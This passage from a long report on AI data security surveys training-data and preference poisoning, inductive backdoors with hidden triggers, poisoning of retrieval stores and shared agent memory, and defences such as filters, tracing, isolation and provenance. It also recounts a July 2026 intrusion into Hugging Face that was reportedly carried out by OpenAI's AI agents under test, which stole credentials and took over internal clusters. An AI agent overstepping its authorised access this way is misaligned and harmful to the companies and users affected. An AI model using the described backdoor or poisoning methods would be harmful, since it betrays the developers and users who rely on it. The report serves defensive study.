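A developer can at least check for Phantom Transfer by asking the finished model about its favourite country. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) made backdoors whose trigger and behaviour are both absent from the training data. The model infers them by combining a pattern in the examples with what it learned in pretraining.

"Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors" describes a model trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film of that series. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. Someone reading the training examples would have found only benevolent goals, and a search for suspicious strings would have failed because the data didn't contain the trigger.

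Draganov and colleagues ran their informed filters on two other datasets from the same study. One contains facts about Hitler that lead a model trained on them to adopt his persona, and the other concerns Israeli dishes. The judge caught every poisoned example in both and raised almost no false alarms. The word-frequency filter caught all of the Hitler examples and none of the dish examples. Inspection can work against this kind of attack if the inspector knows which pattern to look for. The results for these two datasets don't cover the harder case, in which the judge has to discover the pattern itself.

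### Poisoned ratings and preferences

An attacker who poisons preference data may not need to write any text, since swapping the labels on existing responses is enough to train the model to prefer the wrong ones. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this data is supposed to contain harmful requests, because developers use it to teach models to refuse them. A content filter that removed every dangerous prompt would therefore also remove the examples needed for safety training.

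*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested the "thumbs up" attack that Banerjee and Aarne warn about. The attacker has only an ordinary user account and rewards the model for false statements.

Hillel and colleagues first put 200 poisoned records directly into a training set of 2,000. After training, a model with 7 billion weights chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of open ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. An ordinary user can't write the model's answers, so these figures are an upper bound on what user ratings could achieve. The researchers also report that a user could plant invented facts, false financial news and a habit of writing insecure code through prompts and ratings alone.

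Whether this threatens a large service depends again on whether the share or the number of poisoned ratings matters. One person could produce a tenth of 2,000 ratings in a few days, but not a tenth of a million. Hillel and colleagues cite the 250-document experiment as a reason to think that the number matters, although that experiment didn't involve ratings. Older results suggest that the share matters. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), an attack meant to make a model write longer answers failed when 1 per cent of the preferences were poisoned and needed at least 3 per cent. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* calls training on human feedback "surprisingly robust" to its attack, but warns developers against automatically using the ratings of millions of strangers.

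Many developers use preference data to train a reward model, which learns to score answers as the raters would, and then train the assistant to earn high scores from it. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that a reward model trained on poisoned preferences strongly favoured the attacker's answers, while its usual evaluation scores gave little sign of a problem. A developer who checks only those evaluation scores may train the assistant to favour the attacker's answers too.

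### Provenance, tracing and test poison

Since reading the examples is not enough, researchers have proposed several ways to rely less on their content, such as recording which model produced each example. Draganov and colleagues recommend provenance checks alongside tests of the trained model, and Banerjee and Aarne want auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. Neither team measured how much such records would help.

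The Phantom Transfer experiment suggests that recording the name of the model that wrote the data would not be enough. Gemma 3 wrote both the poisoned answers and a clean comparison set, so the same label would have been correct for both. The difference was in the instructions it received. A useful record would have to include those instructions, and the developer would need some reason to trust the record, because a dishonest supplier could leave them out.

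Some changes in behaviour don't require a teacher model to have generated the training data. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on random numbers that no teacher had written, while making the training program ignore selected ones. This changed the models' favourite animal. An attacker would need control over the training program or its settings as well as the data, so for now this is mostly a reason to protect those settings too.

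Researchers have tested, at least indirectly, the advice to avoid teachers from the same family. The comparison by Tang and colleagues shows that following it greatly weakens subliminal learning through numbers, but it offers little protection against Phantom Transfer. Limiting how much data comes from any one supplier looks more promising, because Phantom Transfer weakened as the poisoned share fell, but Draganov and colleagues did not test this as a defence. Lowering the poisoned share also does not always help, since Clarke and colleagues found that adding closely similar clean examples can strengthen a planted habit.

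When a developer notices bad behaviour in a trained model, they can use tracing to look for the training examples that caused it. They could retrain the model without each example in turn, but *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that this takes too much compute for large models. Methods that need less compute estimate each example's effect on the weights, but the estimates are noisy because that effect is spread so thinly over billions of weights.

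*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used the model's internal activations instead. Xiao and Aranguri computed the direction in which the activations shift when the bad behaviour appears and a similar direction for each pair of preferred and rejected answers, then ranked the pairs by how well the two directions matched. They tried this on the preference data that the Allen Institute had used for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The trained model refused dangerous requests but complied if the user added a harmless instruction about formatting. Retraining reduced this behaviour by 63 per cent when the highest-ranked pairs were removed, and by 78 per cent when their labels were swapped.

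This is evidence that tracing can work on a production dataset, and the method cost less than a tenth as much as two alternatives. But the fault was an accident, and nobody had tried to hide its cause. Tracing also needs a behaviour to start from. Xiao and Aranguri can help with this by grouping examples to suggest unknown behaviours, but a backdoor that never appears in testing may leave nothing to trace. Phantom Transfer would also be difficult to trace. If every example contributes a little, the ranking won't single out a few responsible examples, and the developer might have to discard the whole dataset.

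Tracing a model's fault to particular training data does not prove an attack. Li and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's safety training, so the trace may lead to a supplier who did nothing wrong.

Developers can also plant known bad examples in their own data and count how many the filters catch. Banerjee and Aarne propose a more demanding version, in which the US government would organise exercises where outside security companies try to poison leading models. That remains a proposal, but Draganov and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they tested their filters against older attacks. Both the word-frequency filter and the uninformed judge caught every example of a backdoor that used a strange trigger word. A developer who had planted only that kind of poison would have rated both filters as perfect, even though both let through at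 least 94 per cent of the Phantom Transfer data.

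## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face through a dataset

Developers often download public training data from a platform rather than from the people who created it. Hugging Face, one of the most widely used platforms, lets anyone upload and share models and datasets. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, and from there reached its internal systems. OpenAI later attributed the attack to its own AI agents, which it was testing at the time.

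The attack targeted the program that opened the dataset, so unlike data poisoning, it did not require a model to learn from the data. The attack is still relevant to poisoning because an intruder inside such a platform may be able to alter other people's data after they have checked it.

### From one dataset to the internal clusters

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while it was still assessing the damage, and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, which ran from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July and included preparation on other organisations' machines. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to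 *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a blog post by the company noze.

The intruder got in through a worker, a program that reads uploaded datasets and converts them to a common format. Each dataset can include a configuration that specifies where the data is and how to read it. Both flaws the intruder used were in the software that follows these configurations.

The first flaw let a dataset refer to files on the worker. The worker read these files as if they were part of the dataset and returned their contents, which included credentials and the worker's source code. The second flaw was that the worker evaluated a configuration template while reading the configuration, which ran code the intruder had put there.

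The disclosure had described both flaws as ways to run code, but the security company Elastic notes that the timeline showed that the first flaw only revealed files. A rule against running code from datasets would therefore have prevented attackers from exploiting the second flaw but not the first.

From the worker, the intruder took control of the machine it ran on and gained access to credentials for the company's cloud account and its clusters, which are groups of machines that software manages together. On Saturday evening, the intruder used a single stolen credential to gain full administrative control of several internal clusters. According to noze, that credential had far more permission than it needed. The intruder also found a key to the company's private network, which had 181 enrolled devices, and a credential that allowed changes to the company's source code.

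### Why a dataset can carry code

Many datasets come with instructions for reading them, because the data may be split over thousands of files or include pictures that must be matched to captions. Some publishers include a loader, a small program that assembles the data, so users who run it are running a stranger's code on their own computers.

A template is less obviously a program, because it is text with blanks that software fills in, such as a file name with a changing number. But many template languages can also do calculations and call functions, so software that evaluates an outsider's template may carry out the outsider's instructions.

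Model files can have the same problem. Developers have long saved models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call almost any function, so opening a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code. Files in Safetensors, a newer format that Hugging Face promotes, store only arrays of numbers and a short description of them, so they contain no code to run. Plain text and simple tables offer similar protection for datasets.

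Using such formats throughout would have removed the need for the template. But the first flaw shows that a file can be dangerous without containing code. It involved HDF5, a scientific data format in which one file can refer to contents stored in another. To be safe, a format must also prohibit references to files outside the dataset, or the loading program must not follow them. Even then, an attacker could use a malformed file to exploit a bug in the loading program and take control of it.

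The main file's format also doesn't protect against the other files in the same folder. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports on a fake version of a Llama model that the security company JFrog found on Hugging Face. Its configuration pointed to Python files that stole credentials. Anyone who loaded the model with the option to trust the publisher's code would have run those files before loading any weights. The same account later published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the day the first appeared, and JFrog found no sign that the code had sent anything back from a real victim.

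### Isolated workers

Since no format rules out every attack, a platform has to assume that an attacker will eventually use a dataset to take over the worker that reads it. The damage depends on what that worker can access. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), Hugging Face's workers had access to secrets, internal networks and cloud credentials.

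An isolated worker would have none of these. The platform could start a fresh virtual machine for each dataset, give it only that dataset, collect the converted copy and then delete the machine. An intruder who ran code there would find only the dataset they had uploaded. This takes more computing time than sending many datasets through the same worker, but it limits the damage from flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

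Isolation protects integrity as well as secrets. An intruder who controlled a worker that handles many people's datasets could write altered copies of all of them. If each dataset were processed on a separate machine, the intruder could corrupt only their own dataset.

Hugging Face's workers ran in containers, which keep programs apart but share the operating system of the machine they run on. The intruder reached that machine by starting a new container with special privileges and access to the machine's files. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* lists this as one of seven steps, all of which use long-known techniques. A cluster can automatically refuse to start such containers, and Hugging Face says it has since tightened its rules about what may run.

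Chizhik (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Hacked* that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls as a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests submitted code. The comparison is sensible but may set a low standard. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media, a trade publication, that dataset pipelines and automated build steps both get almost no security scrutiny. A better model for a platform is a build service that expects hostile code from strangers.

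### Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions

A stolen credential is less useful if it soon expires. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an outside analysis, gives an example from this intrusion. The intruder copied a temporary cloud credential into a public repository. It was issued at 18:01 on 11 July and expired at 00:13, a little over six hours later. It reached the repository two to three hours after issue, so anyone who found it there would have had three or four hours to use it. A database credential in the same material had no expiry date and would have worked until somebody replaced it.

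A six-hour credential lifetime was too long to stop this intruder, though. By noze's account, the intruder controlled a cluster machine at 19:53 and had administrative access to several clusters at 22:43, less than three hours later. Credentials would have had to expire within minutes to interrupt that sequence. Even then, an intruder who still controls the machine can often request a new credential when the old one expires.

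The intruder also took a key that the company used to sign identity tokens, the short-lived credentials its programs use to identify themselves to one another. With that key, the intruder could make valid tokens at will. Short token lifetimes give little protection if a compromised program can read the signing key. Companies can keep such keys in separate hardware or in a signing service that never reveals them, but they must also limit who can request signatures.

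Giving credentials narrower permissions would probably have helped more than shortening their lifetimes. If the credential that gave access to several clusters had worked on only one, the intruder would have needed another way into each of the others. Hugging Face has since given each cluster separate credentials, according to ZenML.

### Restricted network access

According to Elastic, the intruder first tried to make the dataset loader fetch data from the metadata service, an internal address that a cloud machine can query for credentials. This failed because the loader allowed only addresses on an approved list. The intruder then turned to files on the worker, which the list didn't cover.

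The list was part of the loader, so once the intruder could run other code on the worker, they could bypass it and contact the metadata service directly. A block in the network itself would have stayed in place even after the intruder took over the loader. ZenML reports that Hugging Face now blocks all programs in its containers from reaching the service.

Outgoing traffic needs limits as well. The intruder sent commands and collected results through public services, such as sites for sharing text. A worker that converts datasets does not need to contact those sites, and a short list of permitted destinations would have blocked that traffic. The intruder also passed messages through datasets on Hugging Face, which is harder to prevent because workers need to communicate with the platform. The platform could allow each worker to write only the converted copy of the dataset it was given, though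 an intruder could still hide stolen information in that copy if the worker had access to any.

### Detection and repairs

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts through security records for signs of an attack. The system connected suspicious activity from several parts of the company's monitoring, but ZenML reports that it rated the activity as less serious than it was and did not alert the staff on call. Once the security team became involved, it shut down the software that evaluated the templates and cut off internal network access.

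About 39 and a half hours passed between when the intruder gained control of several clusters and the last recorded action. An intruder who wanted to poison data could have used that time to replace files, and users could have downloaded the replacements before anyone responded.

A simpler alert might have shortened the delay. Elastic recommends one that triggers whenever a data-processing program unexpectedly starts a command shell or a download tool, because converting a dataset rarely requires either. Elastic sells software that does this, but the method doesn't require its product. The alert would not have detected exploitation of the first flaw, because the worker was only reading files.

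To investigate, the company gave the recorded actions to language models. The first models it tried, through commercial services, refused to analyse the attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and this also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, and replaced the affected credentials. It changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. ZenML adds that the company rebuilt its core clusters from scratch and replaced credentials even for clusters the intruder had not directly accessed. Hugging Face's monitoring now also flags tokens used from an unexpected place.

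### What the company found unaltered

The company examined several kinds of stored data, and its evidence is stronger for some than for others. The table combines information from the disclosure, the timeline summary and noze's account.

| Stored data | What Hugging Face reported | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Five datasets linked to cybersecurity tests | The intruder accessed them | Reconstructed actions and the datasets' names and files |
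| Other public models and datasets, and hosted apps | No evidence of tampering; later described as unaffected | The company's investigation |
| Internal database of the dataset service | The intruder read it but did not write to it | Network records rule out bulk copying |
| Source code | The intruder had write access but made no unauthorised changes that the review could find | Review of changes, branches and automated workflows |
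| Published software packages and container images | Unaltered | Cryptographic hashes matched the expected values |

The only customer records the intruder read concerned searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face said the intruder accessed five datasets. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) describes a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that the intruder extracted parts of three. These figures may not conflict, since the intruder could have accessed some datasets without extracting data from them.

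The finding about the published software is the strongest, because comparing hashes tests the files themselves. It is convincing only if the intruder could not also replace the expected hashes, and if the source code had not been tampered with before the company built the packages and recorded those hashes.

Among the intruder's files, the outside analysts found signs of a change to a container image, but they could not work out its purpose. This doesn't contradict the company's finding, which covers published images, since the changed image may never have left the internal systems. Still, the evidence suggests that the company should also check the internal images it uses to build software and process data.

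### From "no evidence" to proof

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said that it had "verified" its packages and container images as clean, but only that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets. How much the second statement reassures users depends on where investigators looked and whether tampering would have left a trace there.

When the investigators ran a plain search of the records, they found only about a quarter of the stolen credentials, because the intruder had encoded much of the stolen material. They found the rest in the same records after recovering the key to the encoding.

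Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes a similar point about two other findings. The intruder had write access even though no unauthorised package was released. Records that show no bulk copying don't prove that nothing left the company. The analysts who examined the intruder's public repositories recovered 510 files and other objects, including internal configuration records and working credentials.

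To prove that a public dataset is unchanged, the company would first need a hash of every file, recorded before 9 July and stored where the stolen credentials gave no access. It would have to check every file, because a sample could easily miss a small attack. If an intruder had altered ten datasets, a random check of 1 per cent of all datasets would have only about a 9.6 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

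Users who recorded a dataset version's identifier before the intrusion can do part of this check themselves. Hugging Face keeps a history of each dataset, and each version's identifier depends on its contents, so these users can request the recorded version and verify that what they receive matches the identifier. Users who always download the latest version can't do this because they have no recorded identifier to compare it with.

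Owners also update their datasets, so a changed hash doesn't prove tampering. The company would need to know who authorised each change. Its activity records can't fully establish that, because an intruder with the key for identity tokens could impersonate a legitimate program. A digital signature would be better evidence if the owner made it with a key that was never on the platform. This is one reason government guidance recommends signed dataset records.

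The platform's converted copies need their own records because conversion changes the hash. For each copy, the platform could record the hashes of the original and the copy, along with the exact version of the conversion software. A separate, trusted machine could then repeat the conversion and check that the result has the recorded hash. This works only if the software always produces identical files from the same input, which its developers would have to ensure.

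When noze published its post, no outside investigator had publicly confirmed Hugging Face's findings. Hugging Face had said it was working with external forensic specialists. Their confirmation would make an undetected change less likely, but they too would need records from before the intrusion to prove that the public datasets were intact.

### Compromised packages and false suppliers

The intruder's access to source code created a second danger, because Hugging Face publishes software that other developers install. If a malicious change had reached one of its packages, it could have run on the machines of everyone who installed the update. Some of those machines process training data, so an attacker could have gained a way into many data pipelines.

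ZenML reports that the intruder tried to use this access by proposing code changes that would start automated builds and collect more credentials from them. Rules about what those builds could execute blocked the attempts, and no malicious change reached the published software. This is one of the few points where a control already in place is known to have stopped the intruder.

Attackers can also reach users by impersonating a supplier, without breaking into its systems. The security blog Hive Security describes a 2026 Hugging Face repository that copied the description of a real OpenAI model word for word. The repository contained a loader that installed information-stealing software on Windows computers. Within 18 hours, it had become the top trending repository on the site and recorded more than 244,000 downloads. The number of victims is unknown and could be far smaller, since the download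 harmed only people who ran the loader on Windows.

The two attacks call for different checks. Checking for the real supplier's signature would have exposed the impostor, provided that users knew which key to expect. But if an attacker gets a malicious change into the supplier's own release process, the supplier's signature will cover that change too. Users can protect themselves by staying on a version they already trust, recording its hash, and testing each update on an isolated machine before giving it access to their training data. This won't help someone who first installs the software after the compromise, and delaying updates also delays fixes for known flaws.

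## Poisoning document stores and agent memory after deployment

A model trained on clean data and uncompromised machines can still give poisoned answers if, once deployed, it reads documents or saved notes that other people can change. In one experiment, five short texts in a store of 2.7 million were enough to control the answer to a question.

### How a retrieval store chooses documents

A retrieval system first runs each document through an encoder, a model that turns text into a vector, which is a list of usually several hundred numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the system encodes it the same way, finds the nearest stored vectors, and copies their texts into the prompt for the language model to use in its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

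Suppose a shop's assistant fetches two texts for each question, and an employee asks how long customers have to return a laptop. The correct answer is 30 days, but an attacker wants the assistant to say 90. The table uses invented vectors of two numbers each. A text's score is the dot product of its vector and the question's vector, (0.8, 0.6), found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The attacker tries the three poisoned texts one at a time.

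| Text | Vector | Score | Fetched? | Gives the false answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine returns policy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | Yes | No |
| Genuine warranty page | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | Only if no poison outscores it | No |
| Poison that repeats the question | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| Poison that says only "the limit is 90 days" | (0, 1) | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| Poison that does both | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |

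A poisoned text can work only if it does both. One that does displaces the warranty page, so the model receives the false figure of 90 days alongside the 30 days in the genuine policy. The model may still give the right figure, so an attacker has reason to add several such texts. The attack never changes the model's weights, and if somebody deletes the poisoned texts, the next answer will again depend on the genuine documents.

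### From PoisonedRAG to realistic stores

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out these two requirements and tests an attack that meets both. The attacker could add texts to the store but could not read it or send questions to the model. For each of 100 factual questions, the researchers added five texts to a store of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. The system, which used Google's PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the questions. When the added texts only repeated the question, the system always fetched them but gave the attacker's answer 3 per cent of the time. When they contained false passages without the question, it gave the attacker's answer 69 per cent of the time.

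The size of the store gave little protection because a poisoned text competes only with the texts closest to the question. The system also fetched only five texts per question, and about 96 per cent of those were poisoned, so the model rarely received a genuine one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one poisoned text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks had achieved.

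Many companies also split each document into chunks. A second model, called a reranker, then compares the nearest chunks with the question and keeps the best. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that these steps usually stop the older attack. With GPT-4o, they cut its success rate from 88.2 to 13.25 per cent. Splitting can separate the words that match the question from the words that carry the false answer. When chunks were 128 characters long, the best chunk of a poisoned document typically kept only about 32 per cent of the whole document's similarity to the question.

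Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for this kind of system. It succeeded 92.19 per cent of the time and cut the share of questions the system answered correctly from 45.1 to 13.6 per cent. The attacker could insert or edit a limited number of documents and rehearse on public models of the same type as the victim's, but had no access to the victim's own models and did not know its exact chunk settings. When the attacker left the reranker out of the rehearsal, the success rate fell to 55.8 per cent. A company with an unusual private reranker may therefore be a harder target, although the researchers report that the attack transfers well between rerankers of similar design.

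### Memory shared between users

An agent's memory often works like a retrieval store, except that the agent writes the entries. The agent saves a record or summary after each task, and before the next task it fetches the records that best match the new request. Someone without permission to edit the memory may therefore be able to change it by using the agent.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested this on three agents. One looked up hospital records, another shopped in a simulated online store, and the third answered exam questions. All users of an agent shared one memory. The attacker was an ordinary user who could only send requests and read the replies. In the hospital and shopping tests, the attacker tried to make the agent confuse one patient, drug or product with another whenever a later user asked about the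 first.

For each target, the researchers sent the agent 10 or 15 requests containing a false claim that led it to make the substitution. The agent then saved its faulty reasoning as an example to follow. The researchers gradually removed the claim from successive requests until the saved records looked like ordinary work. On average, 98.2 per cent of these requests produced the faulty reasoning, as did 76.8 per cent of the victim's later requests. The second figure ranged from 57.0 per cent for patient numbers to 98.9 per cent for products when the shopping agent ran on GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated requests hardly changed, except that the exam agent's fell by 10 percentage points.

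These memories held far fewer records than those of a busy service would. They started with at most four, and other users added only 30 to 50 requests. When the researchers raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent for patient numbers but stayed above 80 per cent for drugs and products. Requests about different patients are worded very similarly, so the agent probably retrieved harmless records instead of poisoned ones more often.

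Later attacks may need less effort. *InjecMEM* (2026) reports that a single interaction with an agent's memory can steer the agent's future responses towards an output the attacker has chosen.

### Hidden instructions that outlast the page

An attacker can also use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a web page or email for an agent to read. If the agent keeps no memory, the instruction can affect only the session in which the agent reads it. The defender then has to block the page or email or stop the resulting action, but has no stored data to clean.

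Persistent poisoning affects every matching request until somebody removes the entry. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat instructions that arrive in retrieved content separately from those that persist in stored memory. A poisoned entry does not need to contain an instruction. The false returns period in the shop example is a statement, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

The two attacks combine when an agent saves what it has read. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the preference might also forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its working context.

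The researchers tested five open-source memory systems on simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker added text to one tool result in the first session and did not interfere again as the agent carried on with ordinary tasks. When they tuned the text to each memory system, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 9 to 46 per cent of later tasks, depending on the system. It did so at least once in 30 to 71 per cent of runs.

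With the tuned text, the attack worked more often in later tasks than in the session where the agent first read the text. In the memory system Mem0, for example, the success rate was 21.0 per cent in later tasks and 9.7 per cent in the first session. A developer who tests only whether an agent immediately obeys a malicious page could miss much of the danger.

Those runs began with an empty memory. In another test, the memory already held an average of about 48 harmless conversations, and the agent pursued the attacker's goal in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks. That low rate can still affect many users. With the memory system Memora, the attack succeeded at least once in 45 per cent of runs.

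Commercial assistants are vulnerable too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes how outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save invented facts about a user, which the assistants could then use in later sessions. Defensive prompts gave inconsistent protection. Yang and colleagues cite several threat reports, including one from Microsoft's security team in February 2026 about "AI Recommendation Poisoning", the manipulation of AI memory for profit.

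### Filters and agreement between documents

Most published defences against retrieval poisoning check texts after the system fetches them and before the model reads them. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) compared several of these defences on four document collections. The table shows how many clean texts each filter blocked and the average delay per question on a computer without a graphics processor.

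| Filter | What it looks for | Clean texts blocked | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | Text that is hard to predict | 0.3% | 0.5 seconds |
| RAGuard | Uneven predictability; unusual similarity to the question | 9.8% | 0.5 seconds |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar texts with shared terms | 5.7% | 0.02 seconds |
| TrustRAG, grouping stage only | Groups of similar texts | 24.4% | 0.1 seconds |
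| Agreement check | Texts that contradict one another | 42.0% | 7.3 seconds |

The agreement check keeps the largest set of fetched texts that do not contradict each other. At the measured rate, if only one document contained the correct answer, the check would remove that document about four times in ten. If three of five fetched texts are poisoned and agree with one another, the check can also keep those three and discard the other two. Agreement is useful evidence only if the documents come from independent sources and the attacker controls a minority of them.

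The filters that need less computation reduce answer quality less, but some miss most of the poisoned passages. The perplexity threshold missed all the passages that Zou's team had released, because a language model had written them in ordinary prose. RAGuard missed 19.1 per cent of them. Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the copied question from the start of each passage. The system still fetched 93 per cent of the passages, but RAGuard now missed 76.3 per cent. Its earlier success had depended heavily on the copied question, which an attacker can leave out.

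Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 defence evaluations. At least eight used poisoned text that included the question, and 12 did not report how many clean texts the filter blocked at the setting its developers would use.

A detector can also have a good overall score and still be useless as a filter. Kumar and Sahaym built their own detector and padded poisoned medical texts to the length of clean ones. The detector still scored an AUROC of 0.953, so it usually rated a poisoned text as more suspicious than a clean one. But the padding lowered the poisoned texts' scores so much that 98.6 per cent of them fell below the fixed threshold for blocking, and the detector missed them. *Hidden in Memory* reports AUROC values of 0.93 to 0.99 for detectors that read a model's internal activations, but those figures don't show how well the detectors would work at a fixed blocking threshold.

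Four other defences lowered the success rate of Nie and colleagues' attack only to between 65 and 86 per cent, depending on the model and question set.

Filtering memory entries is no easier. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag malicious requests. A prompt written for the specific attack caught 131 of 135 requests about patients but none of the 135 requests in an online store. A general prompt caught 123 of the patient requests, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that defences which check entries as the agent saves them do much worse once the attack goes beyond direct corruption. For example, two entries may each look harmless and mislead the agent only when it fetches them together.

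*Utility Under Attack* (2026) argues against judging a defence by attack success rate alone. A filter that blocked every document would reduce that rate to zero but make the store useless. Developers should also measure how many ordinary questions the system answers correctly, both during an attack and without one.

### Write permissions, separate stores and source labels

A company can limit who can add documents to the store instead of trying to recognise poisoned ones. If only a few named employees can change the shop's policy documents, an outsider can't add a false returns period without taking over one of their accounts. An assistant that handles customer emails has to accept text from strangers, but the company can keep those emails in a separate store and answer policy questions only from the approved documents. This advice is based on what the attacks require, not on a trial. An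 insider with write permission could still poison the approved store.

Giving each user a separate memory would block the route that Dong and colleagues used, which relied on a shared memory. They object that an attacker could take over the victim's account. That is considerably harder than using one's own account, so separation would still help, though they did not measure by how much. However, the agent could no longer use examples from other users' tasks. Separation also doesn't stop a malicious email from poisoning the memory of the person who receives it.

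A source label records where an entry came from, but whether it helps depends on how the system uses it. *Utility Under Attack* tested ranking entries by the sum of their similarity to the request and a trust score for their source. The result was statistically indistinguishable from having no defence (p = 0.80).

In the shop example, the poisoned text scores 0.94 and the warranty page 0.80, so a penalty for untrusted sources must exceed 0.14 to keep the poisoned text from displacing the warranty page. That penalty would also exclude an honest customer email that outscored the warranty page by less than 0.14. *Utility Under Attack* proposes limiting how much of the prompt untrusted entries may fill, but does not implement this.

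Labels worked much better as a strict limit on what an entry could authorise. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence that binds each entry to its origin when the agent saves it. An entry from an untrusted source can't, for example, supply the address to which the agent sends data, unless something raises the entry's authority. In tests of four published attacks on agents using eight models, none of 1,152 attempts succeeded, compared with 38.2 per cent without the defence. The agents completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks both with and without it.

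One of those attacks sent private data to an outsider, and a model that judged the content still let 43.8 per cent of attempts through. Tracking how entries descended from one another gave no protection. These tests measured harmful actions, so they do not show whether an agent would repeat a false statement from an untrusted entry. Removing the ability to raise an entry's authority also made the agent less useful, so someone has to decide when an entry's authority may be raised.

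A memory entry has to keep the label of its original source when the agent rewrites it. If an agent summarises a malicious email and the system labels the summary as the agent's own work, the malicious content appears to come from a trusted source. *Ground Truth First* (2026) calls this laundering and notes that it can also happen when a trusted tool repeats the attacker's text or when the attacker manufactures supporting evidence.

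### Expiry, rollback and recovery

Expiry dates would limit how long a forgotten entry can do harm, though the evidence for them is indirect. Yang and colleagues found that the attack weakened in four of their five memory systems as more sessions passed. In Letta, it still affected about 15 per cent of tasks more than 30 sessions later. An expiry date would have removed the original entry there, but not newer copies with later dates. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can add poison shortly before the victim uses the agent. Expiry can also make answers worse by removing old entries that are still correct and useful.

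Recovering from a poisoned document is fairly simple once someone finds it. The operator deletes the document, rebuilds the index without the document's chunks, and clears any saved answers that relied on it. The model needs no repair. The operator can then repeat the affected questions to check the result.

A trained model is much harder to repair, because deleting a document from the training set does not change the model's weights. The developer can retrain from a checkpoint saved before the poison arrived, but if the poison was in the pretraining data from the start, the developer has to start over, which takes weeks for a model like Olmo 3. Further training on clean data is faster but unreliable, as the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues showed.

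Agent memory is harder to clean than a document store because poison can spread to new entries. An agent may fetch a false preference, act on it, and save a record of what it did. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tuned text, these later entries supplied at least some of the poison in 37 to 63 per cent of the sessions where the agent fetched any. Deleting only the original entry would have left them in place.

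To find the copies, the operator needs a record of which entries the agent had fetched when it wrote each new one. The operator can then delete the original and every entry derived from it. Without such a record, the safer choice is a rollback, which restores a saved version of the whole memory from before the attack. This removes copies that nobody has identified, but it also discards all legitimate entries saved since that version.

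Operators must prepare for either method in advance. *Ground Truth First* cites a survey of memory security which concludes that developers have to protect data from the time they store it, not only when the agent retrieves or acts on an entry. This means recording where the data came from, keeping earlier versions and setting retention rules.

Cleaning the memory does not reverse what the agent has already done. The company would still have to trace any invoices the agent forwarded and correct any records it changed. If the developer has used the agent's conversations as training data, the poison may have reached the weights of a later model.

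## Government guidance and law on securing AI data

Tracing poisoned data or restoring an earlier version depends on records kept before the attack. *AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies, explains what to record and how to protect stored data. A European Union law names data poisoning, but it gives much less detail, and its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

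### Audience and risks

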